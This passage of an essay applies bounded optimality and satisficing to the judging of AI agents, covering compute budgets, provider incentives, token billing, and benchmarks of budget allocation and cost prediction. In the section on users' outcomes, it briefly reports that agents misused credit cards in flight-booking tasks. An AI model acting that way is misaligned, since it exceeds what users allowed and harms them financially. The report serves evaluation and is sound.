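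*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes the model, which maps an input to an output and retains nothing, from the agent, which wraps the model in a loop with memory and actions. Foster notes that an agent is still limited by its available actions, interfaces, permissions and computing power. A judge can usefully list these limits, along with staff time, before testing. An assistant that isn't allowed to open its user's calendar will schedule meetings badly however capable its model is, and if the provider set that permission, the provider should have to justify it.

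### When the limit becomes an excuse

The provider usually chooses the machine as well. If it chooses one that is slow enough, it can run an agent that is bounded-optimal and still serves people badly. In the 1995 example with three decision procedures and a deadline of 4 seconds, the best program earns only 0.2. Faster machines would change that:

| Speed, compared with the original machine | Best procedure that finishes in 4 seconds | Value |
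|---|---|---|
| 1 to just under 1.25 times | $r_1$ | 0.2 |
| 1.25 to just under 1.75 times | $r_2$ | 0.5 |
| 1.75 times or more | $r_3$ | 0.7 |

A judge can test the provider's choice by checking whether a larger budget would change the outcome. Gains can come in steps, so the judge needs to try several budgets, including a generous one. Here a machine 20% faster makes no difference, and a judge who tried only that one would wrongly conclude that speed was not the problem. Beyond 1.75 times the original speed, a faster machine brings no further gain, so the provider can fairly refuse to spend more.

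Results from real models do not always improve with more reasoning effort. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse with low reasoning effort than with none. ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, so chance may explain some of the difference. The reasoning setting is also a poor measure of the total budget, because the run at maximum effort was the cheapest of the six in that harness. Evaluators need to measure separately how well a model uses its budget.

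The other test is whether users would pay for the extra computation. Suppose an answer of quality 1 is worth £1 to the user, and lower quality is worth proportionally less. Raising quality from 0.2 to 0.5 is then worth 30p, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 is worth 20p. If the first improvement costs 10p a request and the second a further 25p, users should want only the first. A provider that stays on the original machine denies them an improvement they would pay for.

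This test has two weaknesses. People with little money will offer less for the same help, so a judge can fall back on a minimum level of service for each group that does not depend on what the group can afford. People also cannot easily price an answer they have never seen, so the judge can show users the answers from both machines before asking what they would pay.

Without tests like these, a provider could defend almost any agent by naming a limit under which it is optimal.

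### What the user pays and what the provider pays

Computation costs users time and costs providers money. Russell and Subramanian analyse the simplest case, in which each unit of delay costs the same amount, $c$. Their examples are consulting a lawyer, keeping a taxi waiting and dithering over an investment. If a program runs $m$ procedures in turn and then acts on the best result, its value is

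$$V = Q_m - c \sum_{i=1}^{m} t_i,$$

where $Q_m$ is the highest quality among the procedures and $t_i$ is the running time of each. As with a fixed deadline, a single procedure is enough. By Theorem 2, the best one has the highest $q_i - c t_i$, its quality minus the cost of its time. They add that a constant cost can only be an approximation for short delays, because the utility at stake is finite and a delay cannot go on reducing it forever.

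The theorem has one penalty for computation time, but when a company runs an agent for other people, there are at least two. Suppose a quick program gives an answer worth 6 to the user and takes 1 unit of computation, while a thorough one gives an answer worth 10 and takes 4. Each unit makes the user wait, which reduces the user's benefit by 0.5. The company earns half the answer's value, before any reduction for waiting, and pays 1 for each unit.

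| | Quick | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the user after waiting | 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Provider's profit | 3 − 1 = 2 | 5 − 4 = 1 |

The thorough program is better for the user, and the quick one is better for the provider. If the user pays the provider's earnings, the user keeps 3 from the thorough program and 2.5 from the quick one, so the two still prefer different programs. On a machine that can run both, users lose 2.5 under the provider's best program. This is an objective shortfall, because that program is chosen to maximise profit instead of users' good.

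Suppose the provider replaces the machine with one that can run only the quick program. That program is then the best the machine can do for users, so the objective shortfall disappears and the agent is bounded-optimal for their utility. Users still get 5.5, which is 4.5 less than the 10 they would get from an ideal agent that needs no time to think. On the larger machine, this loss consists of a resource shortfall of 2 and an objective shortfall of 2.5. On the smaller one, it is all resource shortfall, so the provider's choice of worse hardware makes a conflict of interest look like a technical limit.

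That doesn't settle whether the provider should run the thorough program. It gives the user 2.5 more before any payment, but it needs 3 more units of computation, which cost 3. Users would not cover that cost even if they knew exactly what they were missing. At lower prices the answer changes:

| Price of a unit of computation | Profit from quick | Profit from thorough | Extra cost of thorough | Worth 2.5 to the user? |
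|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | No |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.25 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 1.50 | Yes |

The middle row shows the case to look for, where the extra computation is worth more to the user than it costs, but the provider earns more from the quick program. If users pay the provider's half themselves, an extra charge between 0.25 and 0.5 for the thorough answer would benefit both. Below a price of about 0.67, the provider chooses the thorough program without such a charge, and above about 0.83, the quick program is justified.

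A judge needs the provider's own costs to run this check, and outsiders seldom have them. ARC Prize calculates the dollar amounts in the ARC-AGI-3 table from public retail prices, which are right for estimating what a customer would pay but include the provider's margin.

### How ChatGPT decides how much to think

OpenAI has repeatedly changed how much computation ChatGPT users get by default. Fortune (2025) reported that the ChatGPT version of GPT-5, launched in August 2025, was a system of several models with a router, software that decided when a question needed deeper reasoning. Some users found the router opaque and unreliable. Some also suspected that it sent costly requests to cheaper models, according to The Decoder. They could not check this because they could not see why the router chose a particular model. OpenAI responded by letting users choose between automatic, fast and thinking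 modes, and it temporarily raised the weekly limit on thinking for paying users.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record what followed:

- On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped switching free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan to the reasoning model automatically. They now got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected reasoning from a menu. OpenAI's stated reason was to maximise choice.
- On 10 January 2026, it shortened two of the thinking settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened a third, called Extended, by mistake, and restored it on 4 February.
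- On 17 March, it moved automatic switching on paid plans into a settings menu.
- On 29 September, it introduced a plan at $500 a month that includes a faster service tier for Astra.
- On 7 October, it announced GPT-6 Sol for paid plans and GPT-6 Luna for free and Go users.

The name ChatGPT therefore covers many programs, so anyone judging it has to state the plan, the setting and the date. Results from a December test of the Extended setting would have been wrong for most of January, and people outside OpenAI might not have known.

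The December change fits what the quick-and-thorough example predicts for a service whose income does not grow with the work it does. The Decoder describes the new default as the fastest and cheapest model in its series. Free users pay nothing per answer. OpenAI began testing advertising on the free and Go plans in February, but ads bring in no more money for an answer that takes more computation, unless better answers keep people coming back. This incentive does not prove that OpenAI made the change to save money, since many people dislike waiting and reasoning models can take several minutes.

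Users' preference for speed is weak evidence about their interests, though. They notice a delay immediately, but they may find a mistake weeks later or never. Someone who couldn't tell the answer worth 10 from the one worth 6 would notice only the wait, which subtracts 2 from the first and 0.5 from the second, and would always choose the quick program. A provider that sets thinking time according to such choices will cut it too far, even if it isn't trying to save money. A judge could have experts grade a sample of answers at each setting, then tell users how accuracy differs and ask which setting they prefer.

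### Billing by the token

Developers who use models through an API usually pay per token, and this can reverse the conflict. If the provider in the example offers the same two programs but charges 1.2 for each unit of computation, which still costs it 1, it earns 0.2 on every unit a program uses.

| | Quick | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the user after waiting | 5.5 | 8 |
| Price | 1.2 | 4.8 |
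| What the user keeps | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Provider's profit | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Now the user is better off with the quick program and the provider with the thorough one. Only the contract has changed, while the machine, the programs and the quality of the answers are the same. The provider would do even better with a program that took 8 units to reach the same answer as the thorough one, because the provider would then earn 1.6, while the user would lose 3.6.

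A provider can also charge for computation that never took place. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this could happen, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, and the provider could report four and charge double. The user receives the same text either way and cannot check the count. In the paper's model, the user's utility is the value of the text minus the price, and the provider's is the price minus the cost of computing, so each invented token transfers money from the user to the provider.

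Requiring providers to publish the probabilities behind each token would only partly help. A very unlikely way of splitting the text into tokens would then look suspicious, and Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that a provider cannot expect to find the longest plausible split efficiently. But a provider can profit without finding the longest one, because they built a simple algorithm that finds longer plausible splits and brings in more money than it costs to run. They do not accuse any particular company of doing this.

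Their remedy is to charge by the character. They prove that, among schemes that price each token separately and add up the result, the price must be proportional to the number of characters to ensure that providers never profit from misreporting tokens. Providers would still earn more from longer answers. Charging by the character also doesn't stop a provider from padding the hidden reasoning that users pay for but can't read, or from running a cheaper model than the one on the bill, two practices they mention from related research.

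Someone judging an agent should therefore first find out how the provider gets paid. A provider that charges a flat fee or relies on advertising may use too little computation, so the judge should test whether a larger budget improves the answers. If the provider bills by the token, the judge should instead check whether a smaller budget would give the same answers.

### Agents that bargain with each other

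The value of a machine can also depend on what other people's agents run on. Suppose, for illustration, that a buyer would pay up to 100 for a used bicycle, its owner would accept anything above 60, and each has an agent to haggle for them. Equally strong agents settle on 80, so each side gains 20. A stronger agent moves the price by 10 in its user's favour but costs that user 3 in extra computation.

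| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Weak | Strong | 90 | 10 | 27 |
| Strong | Weak | 70 | 27 | 10 |
| Strong | Strong | 80 | 17 | 17 |

When only the seller upgrades, the buyer loses 10, half of what the deal was worth to them. The buyer's agent may be no worse than before. The 1995 definition treats the seller's agent as part of the buyer's environment, and the best program on the weak machine may earn less against a stronger opponent. The buyer may not notice the loss, since 90 is still below the 100 they were willing to pay, and they might give the agent a good rating. If they make 30 such deals a year, they lose 300.

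Willingness to pay is a misleading test here. Each user gains 7 by upgrading, whatever the other side has, so both would pay for the stronger agent. Once both have upgraded, the price is back at 80 and each user is 3 worse off than at the start. A judge who cares about all users should ask what happens when everyone gets the larger machine, as well as what one user would gain from being the only one to have it.

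Limits on computation can even help both sides. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's theorem about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. If players with unlimited computation repeat the game a known number of times, the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout. Neyman proved that a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. The theorem doesn't guarantee that real agents will find that equilibrium, but it implies that giving every player more memory can remove it.

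Anyone judging a bargaining agent should therefore run it on the same deals against opponents of several strengths, including the strongest its users are likely to meet, and record how much money the users keep in each case. Running it only against copies of itself is not enough, because equal opponents split the gains evenly however weak they are.

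## Measuring how far an agent falls short of the best program

Once a judge has chosen the score, the people and the machine, an agent's distance from the best program is a definite number. Hardly anyone can calculate it, because almost nobody knows what the best program is. A judge can still bound the distance by comparing the agent's score with the scores of known programs and with the highest score any program could reach.

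### Why nobody can check the optimum

The chess computer in Russell and Subramanian's example has $2^{26}$ bits of memory, so it can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Testing them one by one would be hopeless even with far less memory. A 100-bit program is about as long as a dozen letters of text, but there are $2^{100}$ such programs, and a computer testing a trillion of them every second would need about 40 billion years.

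Proving that an agent runs the best program requires showing that no other program is better. Russell and Subramanian do this for agents whose programs are sequences of ready-made procedures. They show that some best sequence runs its procedures in increasing order of quality, which leaves $2^n$ candidates for $n$ procedures. Their mail sorter has 40 networks, which still gives about a trillion candidates, but they can build the best sequence step by step without trying each one. Nobody has a comparable method for the weights of a language model.

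Finding one program that scores higher within the same limits proves that an agent is not bounded-optimal. Failing to find one proves little, because any search covers only a tiny part of the possible programs. The exception is an agent that already scores close to the maximum, since no other program could beat it by much.

Let $S$ be the agent's expected score, $R$ that of the best rival anyone has found, and $C$ a ceiling that no program can exceed. The distance to the best program then lies between two limits:

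$$\max(0,\, R - S) \;\leq\; V(l_{\text{opt}}) - S \;\leq\; C - S.$$

Suppose a support agent resolves 70% of requests, another agent on the same budget resolves 78%, and 5% of requests lack information that any program would need. The best program on that budget would resolve between 78% and 95%, so the first agent falls short by 8 to 25 percentage points. If the score measures benefit to users, this gap is the sum of the objective shortfall and the program shortfall. If the score measures ratings, the gap is how much higher the ratings could be, and closing it could leave users worse off.

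### Rival programs on an equal budget

Good programs to compare an agent against are often easy to set up. They include the agent's previous version, the same model in a simpler loop, and a conventional program with no language model. Song and Zhu (2026), in *A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility*, give an example of the last kind. They used a standard search method to find moves in Tetris, then had language models rework the strategies it found. When they widened the search by one unit, the search alone cleared about 1.4 more lines on average, while the version with a language model cleared about 0.5 more. The pattern held for five models of very different sizes. The program without the model was better and needed less computation.

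The best rival program can change with the computation budget. On 60 competition maths problems, Song and Zhu had one model produce several answers, then chose among them by majority vote or by asking a second model. With five answers or fewer, the second model could do better than the vote. From about 12 answers onwards, using a larger model to write the answers improved the accuracy of the vote more than that of the second model's choices. Song and Zhu suspect that a fixed language model can never raise the return on extra computation once the budget is large, but they offer an informal argument and experiments, not a proof. Their results still give a judge reason to test rivals at the budget users will get.

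The same model with a different prompt or different tools also counts as a rival. Changing only the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. More instructions do not always help. In the Tetris experiment, the shortest of four prompts nearly matched the plain search, while the more elaborate ones did worse. The result also depends on how much work went into each side. An agent that its provider has tuned for months plainly falls short if it loses to a rival someone set up in an afternoon. If the rival loses, more work on it might have changed the result.

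A rival program can also score higher than the agent by chance. With 200 separate requests for each program, the 8-point lead in the support example would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so it might be luck. With 1,000 requests each, the margin is about 4 points. Testing many rivals makes a lucky lead more likely. If 20 rivals are all exactly as good as the agent, the best of them will still seem about 6 points better on 200 requests. The judge should therefore pick the most promising rival on one set of requests and measure its lead on another.

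Some leaderboards, such as ARC Prize's and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, make rivals easier to find by publishing cost beside accuracy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs, using nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. In most comparisons, setting a model to reason more lowered its accuracy, so a larger budget does not necessarily make an agent a stronger rival.

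If one agent on such a list is both cheaper and more accurate than another, the second is not the best choice for its price. The second could still be the best program for its machine, because the two agents may use different models on different hardware, and their prices include different profit margins. For a user deciding what to buy, the comparison in dollars may be more useful.

### Replaying a model's own successes

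An evaluator who has no good rival program to compare a model with can use the model's own past results instead. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that can solve problems one at a time also divide their effort well when several problems share a budget. It used 300 problems in each of three subjects, which were competition maths, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. Each subject's problems were split into 50 sets of six, with three easy problems, two medium and one hard. A problem counted as hard if three reference models wrote a lot while solving it. The models under test did not see the difficulty labels.

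A model gets all six problems at once and scores one point for each correct answer. Without tools, the budget limits how many tokens the model can write. With tools, it limits how many commands the model can use for computation, such as running or testing code. Reading files and writing down answers don't count toward the limit. Wang and colleagues first measured how much each model used when it had no limit, then allowed it 20% or 80% of that amount.

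They compared the result with an "oracle", a calculation of what the same model could have scored with a better division of the budget:

1. The model attempts each problem on its own at five budget levels, five times at each level, which gives a success rate for every level.
2. For each set of six, the oracle considers every way of giving each problem one of the five levels or nothing. There are $6^6$ = 46,656 ways.
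3. Among those that stay within the shared budget, it picks the one with the highest total success rate.

The gap ratio is the share of the oracle's score that the model failed to reach:

$$\text{gap ratio} = \frac{\text{oracle score} - \text{model's score}}{\text{oracle score}}.$$

For example, with tools and a 20% budget, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved an average of 2.60 programming problems per set. Its oracle score was 4.90, so its gap ratio was 47%.

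Wang and colleagues report that the oracle scored higher in 71 of 72 combinations of model, subject, setting and budget. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8 on maths with tools and a 20% budget, where both scores were 4.46. The table gives each model's gap ratio, averaged over the three subjects.

| Model | No tools, 20% budget | No tools, 80% budget | Tools, 20% budget | Tools, 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
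| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47% | 31% | 25% | 21% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 29% | 23% | 8% | 9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52% | 35% | 22% | 19% |
| Hy-3 | 42% | 23% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 23% | 31% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 26% | 13% | 6% |

A larger budget usually narrowed the gap, but when the budget for Hy-3 with tools quadrupled, its score on abstract reasoning fell from 1.22 to 0.80.

The models often failed to move on from a problem. In one run with tools, DeepSeek-Chat used all ten of its commands on a single easy problem, got it wrong and never attempted the other five. It had solved four of those five in separate runs, using two commands each. At the 20% level, four of the six models most often missed points because they had wasted the budget on other problems. At the 80% level, four models most often lost points by starting a problem they could solve and stopping before submitting an answer.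 Without tools, every model did worse on the last problem in a set than on the first, although the order was random.

General ability was a poor guide to the gap. Wang and colleagues found gap ratios up to 60.6 points apart between models that scored within two points of each other on an index combining more than fifty benchmarks. The largest difference was on abstract reasoning with tools and a 20% budget, where GPT-5.5 had a gap ratio of 63.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 had 2.8%. In that test, GPT-5.5 had two commands for six problems and Opus had one. When each had six commands, their gap ratios were 9.9% and 4.1%. The 60.6-point difference therefore reflects how the two models perform with almost no budget more than how they perform in ordinary use. Both also ran with their hidden reasoning switched off, which is not how everyone uses them.

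### How far to trust the oracle

The oracle can overstate what a model could achieve because it starts with information about which problems the model can solve and how much of the budget each one uses. A real agent has to use part of its budget to find this out.

The oracle also benefits from luck, because it chooses budget levels using the same runs that determine its score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem at each of five levels. With only five runs per level, the best level will show a success rate of about 75% on average, purely by chance. An oracle free to choose any level would count that rate as its expected score. A tight budget limits this effect, and fresh runs at the chosen levels would remove it.

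The oracle's score would also be unfair if reading six problems at once were harder than reading one. Wang and colleagues checked this by showing two models all six problems and asking them to solve only one. Their scores fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points, so the longer text explains little of the gap.

In other ways, the oracle understates what is attainable. It can use only five budget levels, and it counts the whole allowance as used even if the model finished a problem early. It cannot take a method the model worked out for one problem and reuse it on another. Most importantly, it covers only what one model did with one set of instructions, and other programs on the same machine might solve problems that this model never solved.

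Wang and colleagues also replayed the results with the budget split into six equal parts. At the 80% level without tools, the equal split beat the model's own choices for three of the six models according to their abstract, and for four according to their results section. This comparison favors the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any one of 25 separate runs solved it within one-sixth of the budget.

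Neither replay is a program that anyone could run, so a lead for the oracle does not prove that an agent falls short of bounded optimality. Wang and colleagues proved the shortfall in a smaller experiment, still with a 20% budget, in which they gave three models a simple rule to try every problem once before trying any a second time.

| Programming, with tools | Without the rule | With the rule | Oracle |
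|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.10 | 4.90 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 2.92 | 3.90 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 3.00 |

Apart from sampling error, these scores show that the original agents were not bounded-optimal for the programming sets. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, scored at least 1.5 problems per set below the best program. The rule probably works in programming because compiling and testing code quickly shows which problems deserve more effort. In the other subjects it sometimes lowered scores, and Hy-3's score on abstract reasoning fell from 1.22 to 0.48. A second version of the rule, which also limited repeated checking of an unchanged answer, didn't help Hy-3 there either. The oracle scored 3.14 on those sets, so a better program may well exist, but the experiment did not find one.

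### Whether agents can predict their own costs

An agent that could predict the resources a task would need would know when to give up. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models for this ability on box-moving puzzles, web research, software repair and managing a simulated warehouse. They let each model work without a budget limit and recorded the run. Then they replayed the run up to each turn and asked the same model to either estimate a range for the resources still needed or declare the task impossible within the budget.

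All five models were too optimistic on all four tasks, with cost ranges that were more often too low than too high. Even in successful runs, the ranges rarely contained the true cost. The best result was Gemini 3.1 Pro's on the warehouse task, where 50% of its ranges did. Models that were better at a task did not always give better estimates. In web research, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, but 23% of its ranges contained the true cost, compared with 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

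The models were also slow to identify failing runs. In runs that eventually failed, they still classed the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run as soon as the model classed the task as impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Asking for an estimate at every turn also uses tokens, so the net saving would be smaller.

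Training raised a small model's accuracy on the simpler question, whether a box puzzle was still solvable, from about 26% to 90%. Its cost ranges also improved, but even after further training they contained the true cost only 47% of the time. A trained model of the same size reached 78.5% on the warehouse task, so 47% is not a general limit.

An agent that predicts its costs poorly may still be close to bounded-optimal, because a program could stop at the right moments without being able to estimate those costs. But a user who pays by the token needs to know the likely bill before agreeing to it. For that user, an accurate estimate is part of good service, and the judge can include it in the score.

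### Bounds for simple tasks

For very simple agents, theory can replace the search for rivals. Russell and Subramanian consider an agent that learns its decision procedures from experience and then arranges them in the order that seems best. Suppose each learned procedure is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best one with the same running time, and the agent's estimate of each procedure's quality is off by at most $\varepsilon_q$. Their Theorem 7 then gives

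$$V(l_{\text{opt}}) - V(l) \leq \varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q.$$

Using the learned procedures in place of the best ones lowers performance by at most $\varepsilon$. The other term, $2\varepsilon_q$, arises because the agent may overrate the sequence it picks by up to $\varepsilon_q$ and underrate a better one by the same amount. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.02 and $\varepsilon_q$ = 0.01, the agent is within 0.04 of the best program. A judge would like this kind of guarantee because it limits how far the agent can fall short of the best program on the same machine.

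Estimating quality takes a lot of data but no special theory. If scores lie between 0 and 1, about 26,500 test cases are enough to measure one procedure to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. The condition on $\varepsilon$ is much harder to meet, because it requires a guarantee that training has come close to the best procedure of its kind. Such guarantees exist for some simple classes of rules, but nobody has one for training a large language model.

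Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a slightly different measure. At each step, they subtract the value of the action the agent chose from the value of the best possible action, assuming in both cases that the agent acts perfectly from then on. The agent's total loss over a run is the sum of these differences. They tested the theory on two small grid games, one about driving a taxi and one about walking along a cliff.

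One measure of an agent's loss compares its action with the best action, with no allowance for the time needed to find it. The loss therefore includes the shortfall caused by limited computing resources, which no program on the machine could avoid. The measure suits small games, where limits on computation hardly matter, better than it suits a busy assistant.

Qian and colleagues also prove limits on how much the loss can change between training and real use. One part of their bound grows with the square of the number of steps, $H$. If the starting situations stay the same, the part due to a changed environment is at most

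$$H^2 L_s (L_p + 1)\, W,$$

where $W$ measures how much the effects of actions have changed, and the constants $L_s$ and $L_p$ describe how sensitive the task is to such changes. Take both constants as 1 and $W$ as 0.01. Over 10 steps the bound is 2, and the most an agent can earn is 10. Over 100 steps the bound is 200, although the agent cannot earn more than 100, so it no longer rules anything out.

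### Matching the best program on a faster machine

Russell and Subramanian suspected that exact bounded optimality would be too strict for most purposes, so they also defined a weaker standard. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine faster by some constant factor $k$, it does at least as well as any program does on the original machine. In the version that uses averages, there must be a $k$ such that

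$$V(l, kM, \mathbf{E}) \geq V(l', M, \mathbf{E}) \quad \text{for every program } l'.$$

Here $kM$ is the machine $M$ made $k$ times faster. A second version is based on the worst case and applies only to environments above a certain complexity. Both follow computer scientists' habit of calling a sorting method efficient even if another is twice as fast, as long as the ratio of their running times doesn't keep growing with the length of the list.

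The three decision procedures from 1995 show that the weaker standard accepts programs that only need a faster machine and rejects those that would fail at any speed. With a deadline of 4 seconds, $r_2$ earns nothing because it needs 5 seconds, while $r_1$ earns 0.2. But on a machine 1.25 times as fast, $r_2$ finishes in time and earns 0.5, so it passes. With a deadline of 8 seconds, $r_1$ fails for every $k$, because it never earns more than 0.2 and $r_3$ earns 0.7 on the original machine.

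It also allows one program to pass regardless of the deadline. This universal program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then those for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. With the three procedures, it does nothing at first, then runs $r_1$ twice, then $r_3$.

A machine four times as fast is always enough for this construction. Suppose the real deadline is $t$. The planned times double, so the first program with a planned time of at least $t$ has one of less than $2t$. All the earlier programs together take less time than this program, so running the series through this program takes less than $4t$, or less than $t$ on a machine four times as fast. If the programs in the series are only asymptotically optimal, the required speedup is 4 times their own factor.

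When the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, the values are as follows.

| Program | Original machine | Machine four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Best program for these deadlines | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Universal program | 0.16 | 0.55 |

The universal program needs a stopping condition. If there is a deadline, a signal at that time is enough. If an answer instead loses value steadily with delay, someone has to set an aspiration level in advance, which is the quality at which the program accepts its current answer.

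This definition helps designers more than it helps someone judging today's agents. People use an agent on its present machine, where a program that meets the definition may be worthless, like $r_2$ with its 4-second deadline. The definition doesn't limit $k$, although Russell and Subramanian say they would not be happy with an enormous one. It is also no easier to verify, because the program must still be compared with every other program on the original machine.

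A judge can use the idea for a rough diagnosis by giving the agent four times its usual budget and checking whether it catches up with a rival that has the original budget. R³-Bench allows a similar comparison because its 80% budget is about four times its 20% budget. In 21 of 36 cases, a model with the larger budget still scored below its own oracle with the smaller one. This suggests that more computation alone would not fix most of these agents, although a budget of tokens or commands isn't the same as machine speed, and the oracle is not a real program.

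### What happened to the people using the agent

All these methods measure whether an agent completed a task, but a completed task may still leave the user worse off. When Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues examined the records behind their leaderboard, they found agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks. A score for successful bookings would not reflect the misuse unless the scoring rules counted it.

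Results can also change when a person is involved. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group that could use any other source. When given the situations directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group.

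The models in that trial, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but the difference between the two tests is still instructive. Under the 1995 definition, the user is part of the environment, so a medical assistant tested without a patient is tested in the wrong environment. The best program there may be a poor one for real patients, who leave out symptoms and misread advice. Simulated patients did not solve this problem in the trial, because their results did not predict how real people would do.

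Users' own impressions are not a safe substitute. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers working on software projects they knew well. For each of 246 real tasks, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools. The programmers took 19% longer when they could, yet afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, so anyone relying on their impressions would have got the direction of the effect wrong. The study is small, and today's tools are much more capable, so the slowdown may not apply to them.

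Both trials compared having an AI system with not having one, which is a less demanding standard than bounded optimality. To measure how far an agent falls short in users' own results, a judge could randomly assign people to the agent or to its strongest rival, on the same budget, and compare the people's results. If about half of them get a good result, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points with the usual 80% chance requires roughly 1,600 people in each group.

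## Choosing the pass mark: bounded optimality, satisficing or another form of bounded rationality

Whether an agent is good enough depends on more than how close it comes to the best program. The support agent that resolved 70% of requests did worse than a rival that resolved 78%, but its users may still be well served if only half their requests were resolved before. They may be badly served if each failure costs them a month's income. A judge therefore has to choose between a fixed level of service and a comparison with the best program, or combine the two.

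Bounded rationality is the general term for decision-making with limited information, time and computation. Satisficing is one way of deciding under those limits, by taking the first option that reaches a preset aspiration level. People also use the word for judging by such a level. Bounded optimality compares a program with every other program its machine can run, however those programs decide.

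### Simon's first satisfactory option

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) found no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity rank every outcome and calculate the best option. Simon proposed that people often sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, then look for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

This can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about $10^{24}$ variations. When he looked only for one that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of the two positions he tried.

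His other example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. One objection is that $25,000 is better than $16,000, although both are satisfactory. Simon answered that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether anyone will offer $25,000. He also suggested that aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find.

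Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in a sequel the following year. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes his description of a path that allows "satisfaction at some specified level of all of its needs".

A satisficing agent can fall well short of bounded optimality. Simon did not claim that satisficing makes the best use of limited computation, and he wrote in 1955 that the approximations organisms use "may not be the best", even among those they could compute.

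### Where the right level comes from

Russell and Subramanian complain that work on satisficing described many real decision-makers but produced no general method for designing one. For some problems, researchers could calculate the best aspiration level, but they kept the rest of the agent's design fixed.

The house sale is one of those problems. In an appendix, Simon shows that the best acceptance price on any day equals the expected sale price if the house does not sell that day and the seller sets all later prices optimally. The seller calculates these prices backwards from the last day. For example, a seller might get one offer on each of two days, with each offer equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000. If the seller accepts neither, a dealer buys the house for $12,000.

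On the second day, the seller should accept anything above $12,000. A house still unsold that morning is therefore worth ($12,000 + $15,000 + $20,000) / 3 = $15,667, which is the acceptance price for the first day.

| Acceptance price | Expected sale price |
|---|---|
| Any offer | $15,000 |
| $15,000 on both days | $16,889 |
| $20,000 on both days | $16,444 |
| $15,667, then $12,000 | $17,111 |

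All four sellers take the first offer that reaches their level, but only the last does as well as possible. To set their level, the last seller needs to know how likely each offer is on every remaining day. Simon points out that people rarely have this information. He expects them to start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

Choosing the best acceptance price still ignores other things the seller could do, such as advertising or ringing an earlier bidder. A comparison of whole programs would include them. Shlomo Zilberstein, who worked with Russell on programs that act under time limits, accepts that Simon's idea gives little guidance on how to build an agent. He treats bounded optimality as one form of satisficing and as a way to make the idea precise. On this view, the two are compatible because comparing programs can select one that satisfices.

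Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* summarises a computer search for the best strategy in a game of choosing between bets. Looking at a payoff costs the equivalent of 1 cent, and the highest payoff is 25 cents. When one outcome is much more likely than the rest, the best strategy is to look only at each bet's payoff for that outcome and take the first bet that offers about 16 cents or more. In a follow-up experiment, people used this strategy very often in the environments where it was best.

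A rough calculation shows why the level is near 16 cents. If payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 25 cents and the most likely outcome has a probability of 0.6, an agent with a payoff of $a$ cents in hand gains $0.6 \times (25 - a)^2 / 50$ cents on average from one more look. This is more than the 1-cent cost only when $a$ is below about 15.9.

### Theorem 9

Theorem 9 in the 1995 paper makes a more general connection through the universal program. If answers lose value with delay in a known way, this program needs an aspiration level, the answer quality at which it stops. Russell and Subramanian set that level at the quality the best program has reached when it acts. They prove that the universal program then does at least as well as any other program on the original machine, provided it runs on a machine that is faster by a constant factor.

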